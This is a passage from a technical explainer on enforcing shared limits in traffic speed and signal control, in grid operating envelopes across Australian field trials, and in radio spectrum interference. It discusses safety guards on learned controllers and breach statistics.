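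The mask, the guards and the final check all run without a person approving each speed, which would be impossible at 8,040 decisions an hour. U.S. DOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), which reports fewer crashes while the signs were active, describes the wider system as recommending actions to the control room. That description fits the system's other tasks, such as suggesting new signal timings on nearby roads, better than the speed signs.

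### How often the guards changed a decision

Zhang and colleagues counted interventions in 34,032,683 decisions made between 8 March and 8 September 2024. The figures are averages of daily percentages. The peak period is the morning for westbound traffic and the afternoon for eastbound traffic.

| Signs and period | Policy's choice stood | Speed matching | Local maximum | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
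| **Signs with the standard 70 mph maximum** | | | | |
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |
| **All signs** | | | | |
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| Westbound, peak | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
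| Eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

A count of the 8.9 million decisions from the system's first seven weeks gave almost the same percentages. Gigax, in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, reports 70 million decisions in the first year and "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention".

The 98% figure is the most favourable summary of the table. It leaves out the signs with lower maxima and covers whole days, including quiet hours such as nights, when the policy only has to choose 70. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven. According to the 2024 paper, the policy mostly recognised free-flowing and congested traffic correctly and slowed drivers smoothly as they approached a queue. The guards were still needed where drivers moved from one patch of congestion to another, or out of congestion into free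 flow.

Most of the interventions in the all-day figures for all signs occur at signs whose maximum is below 70 mph. In training, every controller had a maximum of 70 mph, and the policy's five inputs don't include the maximum at its own sign. On a clear road, the policy therefore outputs 70 mph at a 55 mph sign every 30 seconds, and the guard lowers it every time. These corrections result more from the missing input than from poor decisions about traffic. Adding the local maximum to the inputs and retraining would probably remove many of them, but would also complicate the training scenario.

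The 2024 paper gives six such signs westbound and four eastbound, while the 2025 paper gives six in each direction. The table fits the 2024 count better. Six of the 34 westbound signs are 17.6% of the total, so a rate of 16.1% means that the guard lowered those signs about 91% of the time. The eastbound figure is 79% if four of the 33 signs have lower maxima, but only 53% if six do, which is hard to explain if the guard acts whenever traffic is light.

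A more important gap is that corrections by the mask do not count as interventions. "Policy's choice stood" means that the guards accepted what the policy chose after the mask had removed the forbidden speeds. The table would look the same whether the policy would have chosen an illegal step in 1% of decisions or in 20% without the mask. The intervention rate therefore doesn't measure how well the policy learned the 10 mph rule, the only rule in the design that comes from the national manual on traffic signs. The researchers released the algorithm along with recorded inputs from a typical rush hour, so someone could run the policy on them without the mask and count the breaches it averted, at least for that one morning.

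### Whether a later guard can undo an earlier one

The guards run one after another, so a later correction could break a rule that an earlier step had satisfied. The following analysis uses the published formulas and is not a finding of the Nashville researchers.

Speed matching cannot break the 10 mph rule. When the policy picks 30, the formula caps the new value at aᵢ₋₁ + 10. When it picks 70, the mask must have allowed 70, so any lower value is also allowed.

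The bounce guard is safe in this respect too. It lowers the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours, so drivers arriving from upstream see no drop at that sign and a smaller drop at the next. However, because the bounce guard runs last, it can override speed matching. If traffic at the middle sign is moving at 58 mph, speed matching would accept 60, but the bounce guard might lower the limit to 50.

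The guard for local maxima is different because it changes a sign after the upstream neighbour has already used the uncapped value. Suppose a sign with a maximum of 55 mph follows one with a maximum of 70. On a clear road the policy chooses 70 for both, so there is no step for the mask to act on. The guard then lowers the second sign to 55, and drivers pass a 70 followed by a 55. The bounce guard does not act, because it applies only to a single high sign between two lower ones, and here there is a stretch of signs at 70.

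A 15 mph step on a clear road is probably not a breach. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as covering signs in a group that indicates slowing traffic, but this step marks a lower maximum on the road ahead. The same step could be a breach when there is a queue. If the program chooses 70, 60, 50 and 40 for four signs in a row, every step is 10 mph. But if the second sign has a maximum of 55, drivers see 70, 55, 50 and 40. These signs indicate slowing traffic, so the first step of 15 mph would break the rule unless SmartWay CS stopped it.

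Whether this can happen on Interstate 24 depends on how the maximum changes from sign to sign. If it never drops by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next one downstream, two neighbouring signs that met the 10 mph rule before the guard ran will still meet it afterwards. If the guard leaves the downstream speed unchanged, the upstream speed is either unchanged or lower, so the pair still complies. If the guard lowers the downstream speed to its maximum, the pair also complies, because the upstream speed is at or below its own maximum, which is at most 10 mph above the downstream one.

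A 65 mph sign between the 70 mph and 55 mph signs would therefore be enough. The six westbound signs with lower maxima are the last before downtown Nashville, so drivers reach them after the 70 mph signs, but neither paper gives the order of those six. Temporary maxima carry the same risk, because an operator who sets one sign to 50 mph for roadworks and leaves its neighbour at 70 mph creates a 20 mph step.

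Zhang and colleagues report no such case. An easy fix would be for the program to apply the local maximum to each sign before moving upstream. The next mask would then start from 55 and allow at most 60, but drivers on a clear road would have to slow down half a mile earlier.

### Safeguards at traffic signals

Most safety rules for traffic lights concern a single junction, so enforcing them takes less coordination than enforcing the rule on speed signs. A green must last long enough for waiting drivers to react and for people to cross. Yellow and all-red periods must separate one movement from the next, and crossing movements must never have green at the same time.

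*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* shows how a mask can enforce such rules, though only in simulation. American controllers commonly divide a junction's eight movements between two sequences, called rings, and give green to one movement from each ring at a time. A barrier separates the main street's movements from the cross street's, and both rings must finish on one side before either can start on the other. The study allows only eight pairs of movements, four on each side of the barrier.

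Before each decision, the program works out which of the eight pairs could legally come next, and the mask removes the rest. The time between decisions varies. The program calculates how long each ring must wait before it can change, and the policy chooses again after the shorter wait. Because the policy has no decision to make during a minimum green, it cannot cut it short.

Meess and colleagues designed their Ingolstadt controller so that a forbidden timing cannot arise in the first place. For each phase, traffic engineers set an earliest time T_min and a latest time T_max for switching to the next phase. The policy produces two numbers between 0 and 1, s₁ and s₂, and the program converts them into a narrower window:

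a_min = round(s₁ × (T_max − T_min)) + T_min

a_max = round(s₂ × (T_max − a_min)) + a_min

With limits of 10 and 40 seconds, outputs of 0.2 and 0.5 give a window from 16 to 28 seconds. The existing controller switches within that window, either once no more vehicles have arrived for a set time or when the window ends. Every possible pair of outputs gives a window inside the engineers' limits, so the researchers argue that even a completely unfamiliar traffic situation would not cause a total failure. The intervention rate of such a system is always zero, however badly the policy performs, so the rate can't be used to judge the policy.

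North American traffic signal cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, a device separate from the controller that measures the voltage on the lamp circuits. If two conflicting movements have green at once, the monitor overrides the controller and switches the signals to flashing. A learned policy could still time the signals poorly, but it could not keep conflicting movements on green.

These checks don't keep traffic within the capacity of the road beyond the junction. Two neighbouring signals can each meet every minimum green time and still send more cars into the street between them than it can hold. The conflict monitor has no data on that queue, so the controllers or whoever coordinates them still have to prevent the overflow.

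### Field trials of learned signal control

One of the first trials of learned traffic-light control on a real street took place in Lemgo, a small town in Germany. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, which ran it, calls its KI4LSA project the first successful field use of reinforcement learning at traffic lights, and reports that travel times fell by about 10%. In the institute's press release, reposted by beSpacific, project manager Arthur Müller says the team built a simulation of the junction using traffic volumes measured at rush hour. The resulting neural network replaced the usual fixed rules and used live data on vehicles, their average speed and their waiting times.

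Müller also warned, in Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*, that the simulation's traffic assumptions did not match reality exactly and that the team would have to adjust the controller. The trial is direct evidence that a learned policy can run a real signal, but it covered only one junction, so it is not evidence of how several learned controllers share a road. A follow-up project, KISLEK, is meant to evaluate the method at several connected junctions.

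The Ingolstadt project had a similar aim for a city with more than 100 adaptive signals. Its researchers tested sensors at an outdoor site and then planned to equip three junctions in the city centre, according to Ingolstadt University of Technology's *The KIVI project (Artificial Intelligence in Ingolstadt's Transport System) is moving on*. These steps were preparation for a trial of learned control and do not show how well it works.

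Google's Green Light suggests traffic signal timings but leaves the decision to use them to people. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes a pilot that began in 2023 in Seattle and a dozen other cities, in which local engineers put the machine-learning system's suggestions into effect. In Seattle it covered five junctions. Because the engineers serve as the check on the system, the results reflect their judgement as well as the system's.

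Controllers that do not learn have also run on real streets. In *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, researchers from two US national laboratories, the University of Tennessee and Amazon describe a field experiment with a controller that uses a model to predict traffic and chooses signal timings based on the predictions.

### Beijing's signals in 2026

Beijing put several automated signal systems into service in 2026, on a much larger scale than the German trials. They differ in how they change the lights and in who applies the changes.

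According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), the system in Haidian district lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Cameras and other sensors supply a live three-dimensional model of the traffic, and a large AI model analyses the flow, queues and congestion. It can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, also gives a range of 1 to 15 seconds and describes the adjustments as autonomous.

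A range of 15 seconds limits the harm a single bad decision can do. A green that would have lasted 40 seconds can last at most 55, so that change makes drivers on the other road wait at most 15 seconds longer. It is unclear from either account whether fixed code enforces the range or the system just tends to stay within it. A limit on each change also does not limit the combined effect if 19 junctions all lengthen the green towards the same street.

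Thirteen of the 19 junctions are in the Sidaokou area, where average speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%, according to Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026). The article calls this the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control.

In Beijing's Chaoyang district, a system from Qianfang Technology has taken over signals at 62 junctions since June. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five cooperating programs, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnostic program looks for more than 30 kinds of traffic event, including queues that spill back into another junction. The optimising program generates new timings and the control program sends them to the signals. The company describes the process as a closed loop.

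The Chaoyang system also manages the street's shared capacity by linking neighbouring signals, so that upstream junctions release cars in batches and do not overfill the next stretch of road. Monitoring shows that delays at the main junctions have fallen by at least 15% on average. Outside the rush hour, a return trip along Chaoyang Road past 58 signals now involves seven or eight stops, down from 18 or 19. The Beijing News' *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) points out that the system relies heavily on sensors and network links, and calls for a plan that lets people take over and quickly return to conventional control if these fail.

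The mapping company Amap launched a third system on 16 November at nearly 100 junctions in Chaoyang and Fengtai. It needs no new roadside equipment because it estimates traffic from Amap's navigation data. According to Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026), the system sends suggested timings to the traffic police, and vehicles now spend 19.4% less time stopped at these junctions on average. Some suggestions change more than the length of a green light, and at one junction the change added a separate green for traffic from a single direction.

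People's Daily Online's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) gives the example of a 100-second cycle in which two roads share green time in proportion to their traffic. If traffic is equal, each road gets 50 seconds, and if it splits 80 to 20, they get 80 and 20 seconds. A guard would still have to check the result. If pedestrians needed 25 seconds to cross during the shorter green, that green would have to last at least 25 seconds, leaving at most 75 for the busier road before any allowance for yellow lights.

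Amap's system suggests new signal timings about every 15 minutes, and more often during rush hour. The traffic authority applies the suggestions, so the system is formally advisory. But at one suggestion per junction every 15 minutes, 100 junctions would produce 400 an hour, and People's Daily Online does not report whether a person checks each one. If the authority's software applies them automatically, the system is closer to closed-loop operation.

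The largest group is in Tongzhou district, where more than 400 junctions switched to responsive control in May, using detectors on the signal poles. ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* describes three modes. In quiet periods each junction adapts by itself, in moderate traffic the signals along a road work together, and at peak times the system coordinates a whole area and diverts traffic around it. ITU lists incomplete or inaccurate data and the response to exceptional conditions as remaining weaknesses.

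ITU also reports that average speed rose by 15.6% and that average travel time on major roads fell by 32.5%. These figures cannot describe the same journeys, because over a fixed distance a 15.6% rise in average speed shortens travel time by only about 13.5%. They presumably come from different roads or periods.

These accounts call the Beijing systems AI, but they do not mention reinforcement learning or explain how the companies trained them. A program that divides green time in proportion to traffic could use a hand-written rule, even if it estimates the traffic with a learned model. The deployments therefore show that automated control can run at several hundred junctions, but Lemgo and Nashville provide clearer evidence about learned policies on real roads.

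## How electricity networks divide a limit among chargers, batteries and generators

Electricity networks can divide a limit in two ways. In one, a central program uses measurements from the whole network to propose a setting for each piece of equipment. In the other, the network company gives each site an operating envelope. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Project EDGE final report webinar* defines an envelope as upper and lower bounds on the power that a site or device may import or export in a given interval. The site's own controller can do anything within those bounds. Australian network companies have tested envelopes in real homes.

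On the street with the 100 kW transformer, a central program would need data on which cars were plugged in and when their drivers had to leave. It could then give 7 kW to a car that leaves in an hour and nothing to one that stays until morning. With envelopes, the network company would send all twenty chargers the same 3 kW limit, without needing any information about the cars.

### A central program for grid voltage

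Grid Mind is a central learned controller. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Diao, Wang and colleagues trained it to keep voltages within 5% of nominal on a simulated transmission grid with 14 connection points and five generators. Each action selects one of five voltage settings for each generator, so the policy chooses among 5⁵ = 3,125 actions.

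The researchers trained it on 10,000 random operating conditions, with each load between 80% and 120% of its usual value. In later runs, they also took one line out of service each time. After a few hundred attempts, the policy corrected the voltages in one or two actions in most cases. The program suggests an action and gives the expected result, and a human operator verifies the action before anyone carries it out, so the design is advisory even though the paper's title includes the word "autonomous".

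Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, rebuilt the experiment and examined which actions the policy chose. With every line in service, the policy succeeded in all 5,000 test cases but used only two of the 3,125 actions. The test was easier than it looked because three generators start with settings above the permitted maximum, so every case begins with a high voltage, and loads in the tested range never produce a low one. An engineer could have specified the same two sets of settings without a learned policy.

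With one line out of service, the rebuilt policy succeeded in 83.8% of cases. When its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action until the run ended, or cycled through the same few actions. An operator who checked each suggestion would probably notice the repetition, but would still have to find a solution for about one case in six.

The original action design also scales badly, because twenty generators with five settings each would give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible actions. Thayer and Overbye instead let the policy change one generator at a time, which reduces the number to 100, plus an option to do nothing. They also modified the learning algorithm to stop the repetition and tested it on simulated grids of up to 500 connection points. They concluded that learned control was promising but did not yet consistently beat conventional methods.

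### From a network model to an envelope

A transmission operator has measurements from most of its grid. Local networks have far fewer, and Jin notes that limited information makes control there more uncertain. An envelope reduces how much the network company has to know, because it replaces the joint constraint with separate limits that each site can check on its own meter. Let L̂ be the forecast load of everything without an envelope, and uᵢ the upper bound for site i. The company chooses the bounds so that

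L̂ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ C

With L̂ at 40 kW, an equal division gives each charger 3 kW. Envelopes are like device ratings that the company can change each interval so that they always add up to what the transformer can carry.

For rooftop solar, the limit applies to power flowing from homes back into the grid. SA Power Networks, which runs the local network in South Australia, began a field trial of such envelopes in September 2021. The company's *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) describes a program that covers more than 75,000 transformers and runs every 15 minutes. The program uses weather data to estimate the load and generation at each customer's meter, and adds these up for each transformer. It then works out how much more reverse flow the transformer can take, and divides that equally among the customers who have chosen flexible limits. Each gets at least 1.5 kW, but no more than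 their solar system can produce.

Suppose a transformer can take 60 kW of reverse flow and the customers without flexible limits already send back 10 kW. Ten customers with flexible limits can each send back 5 kW of the remaining 50 kW. If four of them have systems of only 3 kW, they leave 8 kW unused, so the program runs again and raises the limit for the other six to 6.3 kW.

The guaranteed minimums can add up to more than the physical limit. If clear skies leave only 10 kW to share, the ten customers are still allowed to export 15 kW between them. Single-wire lines to remote farms have little spare capacity, and the minimum there is zero, according to SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*.

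The company has few measurements from its low-voltage lines, so it does not model each one. Its engineers modelled typical networks and worked out how much reverse flow at the transformer would push customers' voltages too high. Each remaining transformer gets the figure for the category it most resembles, based on features such as line length and construction. CSIRO's *Assessing the Benefits of Using Operating Envelopes to Orchestrate DERs Across Australia* (2023) ranks a still simpler method, which considers only the transformer's heating limit, as the least accurate.

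When voltage is the limit, an equal division can waste a lot of capacity. For example, if a line has a limit of 241.5 volts and the forecast at the transformer is 236 volts, there is room for a rise of 5.5 volts. Ten homes are near the transformer, and each kilowatt that one of them exports raises the voltage at the far end by 0.02 volts. Ten more are at the far end, where each kilowatt adds 0.1 volts. One kilowatt from every home therefore adds 1.2 volts, so an equal limit can be at most 5.5 ÷ 1.2 = 4.6 kW per home, for a total of 92 kW. If the company wants the largest total, it gives the near homes 10 kW each and the far homes 3.5 kW each, for a total of 135 kW.

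SA Power Networks divides the capacity equally. A small majority of participants in a national consultation had preferred this approach, partly because it doesn't penalise people for living at the end of a line. Because the choice is about fairness, a more accurate model would not settle it.

### How a line can overload when every site complies

Sites can only keep to the numbers they receive. Let L be the actual load outside the envelopes, B the total amount by which sites exceed their envelopes, and U the total that they leave unused. If the company has handed out all the capacity it thinks it has, then

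overload = (L − L̂) + B − U

where a negative result means spare capacity. Suppose the houses on the street draw 55 kW instead of the forecast 40 kW, and all twenty cars charge at exactly 3 kW. Nobody has exceeded an envelope, but the transformer carries 115 kW. If only ten of the cars are plugged in, U is 30 kW and the transformer carries 85 kW. The forecast was just as wrong, but it did no harm.

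Unused capacity therefore makes envelopes look more accurate than they are. As more homes get batteries that can use the whole envelope, U will shrink. The uncertain part of the load will shrink too, because the company can assume that a customer with an envelope uses the most it permits, instead of forecasting that customer's load.

Errors in the network model have the same effect as errors in the forecast. In the voltage example, if the transformer end is at 238 volts instead of the 236 in the model, the far end reaches 243.5 volts even though every home stays inside its envelope.

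Project EDGE measured such errors in a field trial in the area of the Victorian network company AusNet. Three aggregators controlled customers' solar panels, batteries and other devices. An aggregator is a company that operates many small devices as one portfolio and sells their combined output. AEMO's *Project EDGE Final Report* (2023) compares the envelopes that AusNet issued with "perfect hindsight" envelopes, which analysts calculated afterwards from what had happened.

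AusNet calculated about 90% of the envelopes with an approximation based on smart-meter data and about 10% with an electrical model of the local lines. The approximation tended to allocate more capacity than existed. The day-ahead envelopes that relied only on the electrical model were consistently too low, because of poor forecasts and the safety buffer AusNet added to allow for them. The buffer avoided overloads but blocked exports that the lines could have carried.

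According to AEMO, some envelopes exceeded the true capacity less than 3% of the time. That figure comes from curves that rank capacity from highest to lowest. If the analysts ranked each curve separately, an envelope that was too high at noon and too low at three o'clock could look correct, and the envelopes would have exceeded capacity more often than reported.

University of Melbourne researchers doing modelling for the project found that the forecast of voltage at the transformer end of the line mattered more than the forecast of customers' loads. Updating the envelopes every six hours instead of once a day made them more consistent but released little extra capacity. More frequent updates were impractical because smart-meter data took an hour to arrive on average and up to four hours from some sites.

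### How often sites exceeded their envelopes

Three sets of field results include a breach rate, and AusNet took part in two of the trials.

| Trial | What counted as a breach | Intervals counted | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, flexible exports | Exports above the limit | All 5-minute intervals | Under 0.03% |
| AusNet, flexible exports | More than 0.25 kW above the limit | All 5-minute intervals | 1.43%, or 0.04% without one faulty site |
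| Project EDGE | 0.1 kW or more outside the limit | Only those with reduced limits | 13% |

The large gap between the first and last rows is partly due to how breaches were counted. In South Australia, devices had a limit of 10 kW, or their full capacity, 99.4% of the time on average. A 5 kW system can't exceed a 5 kW limit, so compliance was automatic in most of those intervals. If all the breaches happened in the remaining 0.6%, sites could have exceeded a reduced limit in up to 5% of the intervals that had one.

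In Project EDGE, about 7% of intervals between October 2022 and March 2023 had reduced limits. A breach rate of 13% in those intervals is equivalent to about 0.9% of all intervals. That is still about thirty times the South Australian rate, but EDGE also counted much smaller excesses as breaches.

The sites also had different tasks. Most of the South Australian customers had only solar panels, and their inverters had to do little more than cap output at the limit they received. In EDGE, aggregators were trying to earn money from batteries and other devices while staying within the envelope. The EDGE figure is therefore a better guide to what happens when a controller has its own goal and a reason to use the whole envelope.

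The AusNet trial had only 32 customers. If each supplied the same amount of data, the faulty site exceeded its limit about 45% of the time. One broken installation can therefore dominate a group's average. The harm the site did also depends on how far it exceeded its limit and what its neighbours were doing, which the rate doesn't measure. SA Power Networks now has installers run a short test before they leave, which checks that the inverter is registered, can communicate and obeys a limit.

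About 15% of the South Australian sites had apparent breaches of more than 0.25 kW. The company attributes almost all of them to measurement periods that did not line up with when the limits changed. For example, if a limit drops from 10 kW to 5 kW halfway through a five-minute measurement period, a site that stays exactly at the limit still averages 7.5 kW.

Most of the EDGE breaches were 1 kW or less, and they lasted 1.24 minutes on average. A site exceeded its envelope by more than 5 kW in fewer than 1% of the intervals with reduced limits. Early results looked worse. AEMO's *DER Market Integration Consultative Forum* (2023), a March presentation covering one aggregator, describes compliance in constrained areas as poor. In one mode of the trial, half of the aggregator's active sites exceeded an envelope at least once, on average by 1.92 kW and for about 22 minutes. They never exceeded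 an import limit, the kind that would apply to car chargers, but more than half the envelope was unused in 96% of the compliant periods, so the import limits may have been too loose to test compliance.

Western Australia's Project Symphony had a less clear outcome. According to Western Power's *Project Symphony Pilot Results and Recommendations* (2024), the project recruited 911 devices from 514 customers in the suburbs of Perth, including solar panels, batteries and air conditioners. Technical problems kept nearly 200 of them from joining the coordinated group. The envelopes limited only exports. Some sites followed them, but others exported more than Western Power considered safe, and the company calls the performance "inconsistent". It recommends that the industry first agree on performance standards for measuring compliance.

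AEMO's *Test & Learn Results* (2023) adds that compliance in Symphony was especially uneven when the same devices provided several services at once. A battery might have to follow market prices, support the local line at the evening peak and respond to a sudden loss of generation, all within one envelope. Western Power published each day's envelopes by noon the day before, so they could be 36 hours old by the end of the day they covered.

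The trials in South Australia and at AusNet used fixed procedures, not learned policies, to calculate the envelopes, and the inverters applied the results without a person approving each change. They are field evidence about automated controllers that do not learn. The EDGE breach rate was measured at the customers' connections and holds regardless of what software the aggregators ran, so it does not show whether a learned policy would comply more or less often.

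### Why the sites exceeded them

The three EDGE aggregators reported problems with household load and weather, communication failures, and customers who overrode the settings by hand. Load and weather are a problem because the envelope limits the net flow at the home's connection to the street, but an aggregator controls only some of the devices behind that connection.

Suppose a home may export 5 kW. The house uses 2 kW, so the aggregator runs the solar panels and battery at 7 kW. If someone switches off an oven drawing 2 kW, exports jump to 7 kW and stay there until the controller reacts. An aggregator can avoid this by aiming for exports of 3 kW or less, but this reduces its income. Breaches of the export limit were more common when electricity prices were high, at about 9% of all intervals compared with 2.5% at ordinary prices.

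Small breaches can add up when they have a common cause. If each of twenty sites exceeds its limit by 1 kW for 13% of the time, independently of the others, the excess on the transformer averages 2.6 kW. If a cloud or a price spike affects all the sites together, the total excess can reach 20 kW at once. AEMO's averages for single sites do not distinguish between the two cases.

Some aggregators asked for an envelope that covers only the devices they control, so that other household load, such as an oven, could not put them in breach. The network company would then have to forecast that load itself, and AusNet expected to set lower limits to allow for forecast errors. AEMO suggested that machine learning could make these limits less cautious over time. The trial did not test such envelopes in the field.

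Several controllers can also share a limit within one home, much as homes share a transformer. In some EDGE homes, another company controlled part of the equipment, and the aggregator could not stop it from pushing the site over its envelope. The aggregator installed a relay that switched off the other company's control equipment. This kept the site within its envelope but may have shut down devices that could have run without exceeding it.

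Another cause was administrative delay. When an aggregator signed up new homes, AusNet's envelopes for them arrived later, in one case about a day later. Until they arrived, the aggregator offered the market more power than the sum of the envelopes it had received.

A breach had few immediate consequences. AusNet checked compliance afterwards with smart-meter data, and the trial had no settled penalties. In March 2023, AEMO was still asking the industry who should detect breaches, who should set penalties and who should enforce them. It warned that severe penalties could discourage customers from taking part.

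Newer solar inverters cut their own output when the voltage gets too high, and fuses blow if a line carries too much current. These devices protect the equipment, but they don't necessarily restrict the site that caused the problem. For example, a home that exports too much power can raise the voltage on the street and make its neighbours' inverters cut back instead.

### When the connection fails

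A site that loses its internet connection cannot receive a new envelope. Network companies therefore set a default limit in advance that is low enough to be safe in most conditions, and the site is supposed to return to it. Outages are common. In South Australia, devices could communicate for 89.3% of daylight hours, although some of the gaps were early or late in the day, when there was too little sun to turn on the inverter.

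AEMO tested three kinds of failure in Project EDGE:

- An aggregator lost contact with some or all of its sites. It was supposed to keep its market offers within their default limits, but did not always do so.
- An aggregator lost contact with the market. It was supposed to follow the last instruction it had received, and again did not always comply.
- An aggregator received no envelopes for 48 hours. Its disconnected sites were supposed to return to their default limits, and some did not.

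The third failure is the most worrying for a shared limit. An old envelope may allow far too much power by the next sunny afternoon, and one fault in an aggregator's central software could leave hundreds of homes on old envelopes at once. AEMO recommends on-site fail-safe devices that can detect such an outage by themselves. It also found that breaches were longer and larger in constrained parts of the network, which are more likely to be rural and to have poor internet coverage.

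Symphony also had default limits, and AEMO shows three homes that followed theirs on 15 May 2023. These examples are evidence that default limits can work, but don't establish how often they do.

### Fixed envelopes or joint optimisation

Envelopes are easy to enforce because the network company sends each site a limit, and anyone with the meter readings can check whether the site stayed within it. The company doesn't need to know what devices the customer owns or what their controllers optimize for. A household could replace a simple timer with a learned policy without changing its obligations.

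Envelopes have also proved practical on a large scale. The South Australian trial had 328 customers in pilot areas at the time of SA Power Networks' *SAPN response to AER consultation on Flexible Export Limits*. By October 2025, the company had approved 27,000 customers, and 95% of those offered the choice preferred a flexible limit to a fixed one (SA Power Networks, 2025). Western Power's *Annual Report* (2025) describes a rollout of envelopes in Western Australia, as well as Project Jupiter, a successor to Symphony.

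The argument for joint optimisation is that envelopes reserve capacity for sites that don't need it. For one EDGE aggregator with 95 sites, analysts compared the perfect-hindsight envelopes with what the sites would have done without any limit. Over two months, the sites left almost 4 GWh of network capacity unused, while the envelopes blocked about 1 GWh that other sites, or the same sites at other times, could have used. These totals look too high, because 4 GWh is about 30 kW per site around the clock, which is a lot for an ordinary home. The four-to-one ratio is probably more reliable, but some of the blocked energy might not have been able to flow, because spare capacity on one street can't be used on another.

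A smaller test dealt with that objection. The analysts recalculated a week of envelopes for six neighbouring sites on a constrained part of the network, replacing each site's equipment rating with the aggregator's forecast of what the site could use.

| One week, six sites | Standard envelopes | Recalculated envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that the sites wanted | 2,103 kWh | 2,103 kWh |
| Export capacity handed out | 2,452 kWh | 2,103 kWh |
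| Export capacity left unused | 484 kWh | 0 kWh |
| Exports blocked | 135 kWh | 1 kWh |
| Imports blocked | 19 kWh | 16 kWh |

The standard envelopes allocated more export capacity in total than the sites wanted, but some sites still got less than they wanted. Recalculation let the sites export about 7% more energy. It made almost no difference to imports. Sites left more than half of their import capacity unused under the standard envelopes, but hardly any of them wanted more than they had, so there was little demand on the same line for the spare capacity.

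The gain for exports is a best case, because the analysts used forecasts made five minutes ahead. AusNet's real envelopes were up to six hours old, and the aggregators' forecasts were fairly inaccurate that far ahead. Unlike fixed envelopes, forecast-based envelopes would also give aggregators a reason to exaggerate. An aggregator that forecasts a high output gets a large envelope, and can lower its offer to the market later if it doesn't need the capacity.

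Sharing a limit may suit car charging better than solar exports. The University of Melbourne researchers considered giving neighbouring sites a group envelope, so that one could use capacity that another left free. This works for heating limits but not for voltage limits, which depend on where the power enters or leaves the line. In their models, voltage usually limited exports first, while heating almost always limited imports. With only five cars plugged in on the street, a group envelope would let them all charge at 7 kW instead of 3 kW.

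But a group envelope brings back part of the original problem, because a single charger's meter no longer shows whether the group is within its limit. Somebody has to coordinate the chargers and answer for the total. This is fairly easy if one aggregator controls all the chargers, but if several aggregators share control, they need a way to divide the group's limit.

More accurate envelopes also cost more. AusNet believes its statistical method is good enough until roughly 30% of customers have flexible limits, after which it would need more detailed network models. It estimated that continuing with its trial customers and a few more would cost about 3 million Australian dollars, while a system with no cap on customer numbers would cost more than 40 million. AEMO recommends starting with simple envelopes and paying for more accurate ones only where the network is often constrained.

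EDGE's designers considered dividing capacity according to the aggregators' market offers, but dropped the idea because it would have cost the aggregators too much. Another Australian trial, Project Converge, took it up. The trial ran for two and a half years and tested "shaped" envelopes, which take the aggregators' offers into account and give priority to the sites that can supply energy most cheaply (Jones, Watson and colleagues, 2024, *Converge Project final knowledge sharing report*). ARENA, the government agency that helped to fund these trials, reports that shaped envelopes reduced congestion more than ordinary ones did. Each site still receives limits that can be checked on its own meter, so the network company gets some of the benefit of joint optimisation without controlling the batteries. But a customer whose energy is offered at a higher price may get a lower limit than a neighbour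 with the same solar panels.

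## How radio networks negotiate or are assigned shared spectrum

Radio transmitters can cause interference, which is unwanted signal that reaches a receiver along with the one it is meant to pick up. The shared limit applies at that receiver, which may belong to someone else and be many kilometres away, so it is harder to monitor than the load on a transformer, which an electricity company can meter. Independent networks can negotiate to keep interference low, or a central database can assign each transmitter a frequency and a power. A mobile phone operator can also coordinate its own transmitters. Engineers have tried learning controllers for negotiation and within operators' networks, but the database that manages the US 3.5 GHz band follows fixed rules.

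### Why a transmitter cannot measure the harm it does

If transmitter i sends with power pᵢ, and a fraction gᵢ of that power reaches the receiver, the shared limit is

g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + … + gₙpₙ ≤ C

A transmitter's controller has its own power setting, but it cannot directly measure what the other transmitters contribute or the value of gᵢ, which depends on distance, terrain and the direction of the antennas. If the receiver sometimes transmits at a known power on the same frequency, the controller can estimate gᵢ from the strength of that signal, because a radio path weakens signals about equally in both directions. This method does not work if the receiver is a dish that never transmits.

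Many radios check for other signals before they transmit, but they can miss transmitters that would cause interference at the receiver. Suppose two transmitters are on opposite sides of a hill, with a receiver at the top. Each finds the channel empty because the hill blocks the other's signal, so both transmit and their signals collide at the receiver.

Transmissions can also collide because of timing, even when a device first checks that the channel is idle. Yu, Liew and Wang (2019), in *Non-Uniform Time-Step Deep Q-Network … in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*, describe a Wi-Fi device that shares a channel with a network on a fixed timetable. The Wi-Fi device can find the channel idle and start transmitting just before the other network's time slot begins. Their learned alternative adjusted its transmissions to such neighbours by trial and error, but this was shown only in simulation.

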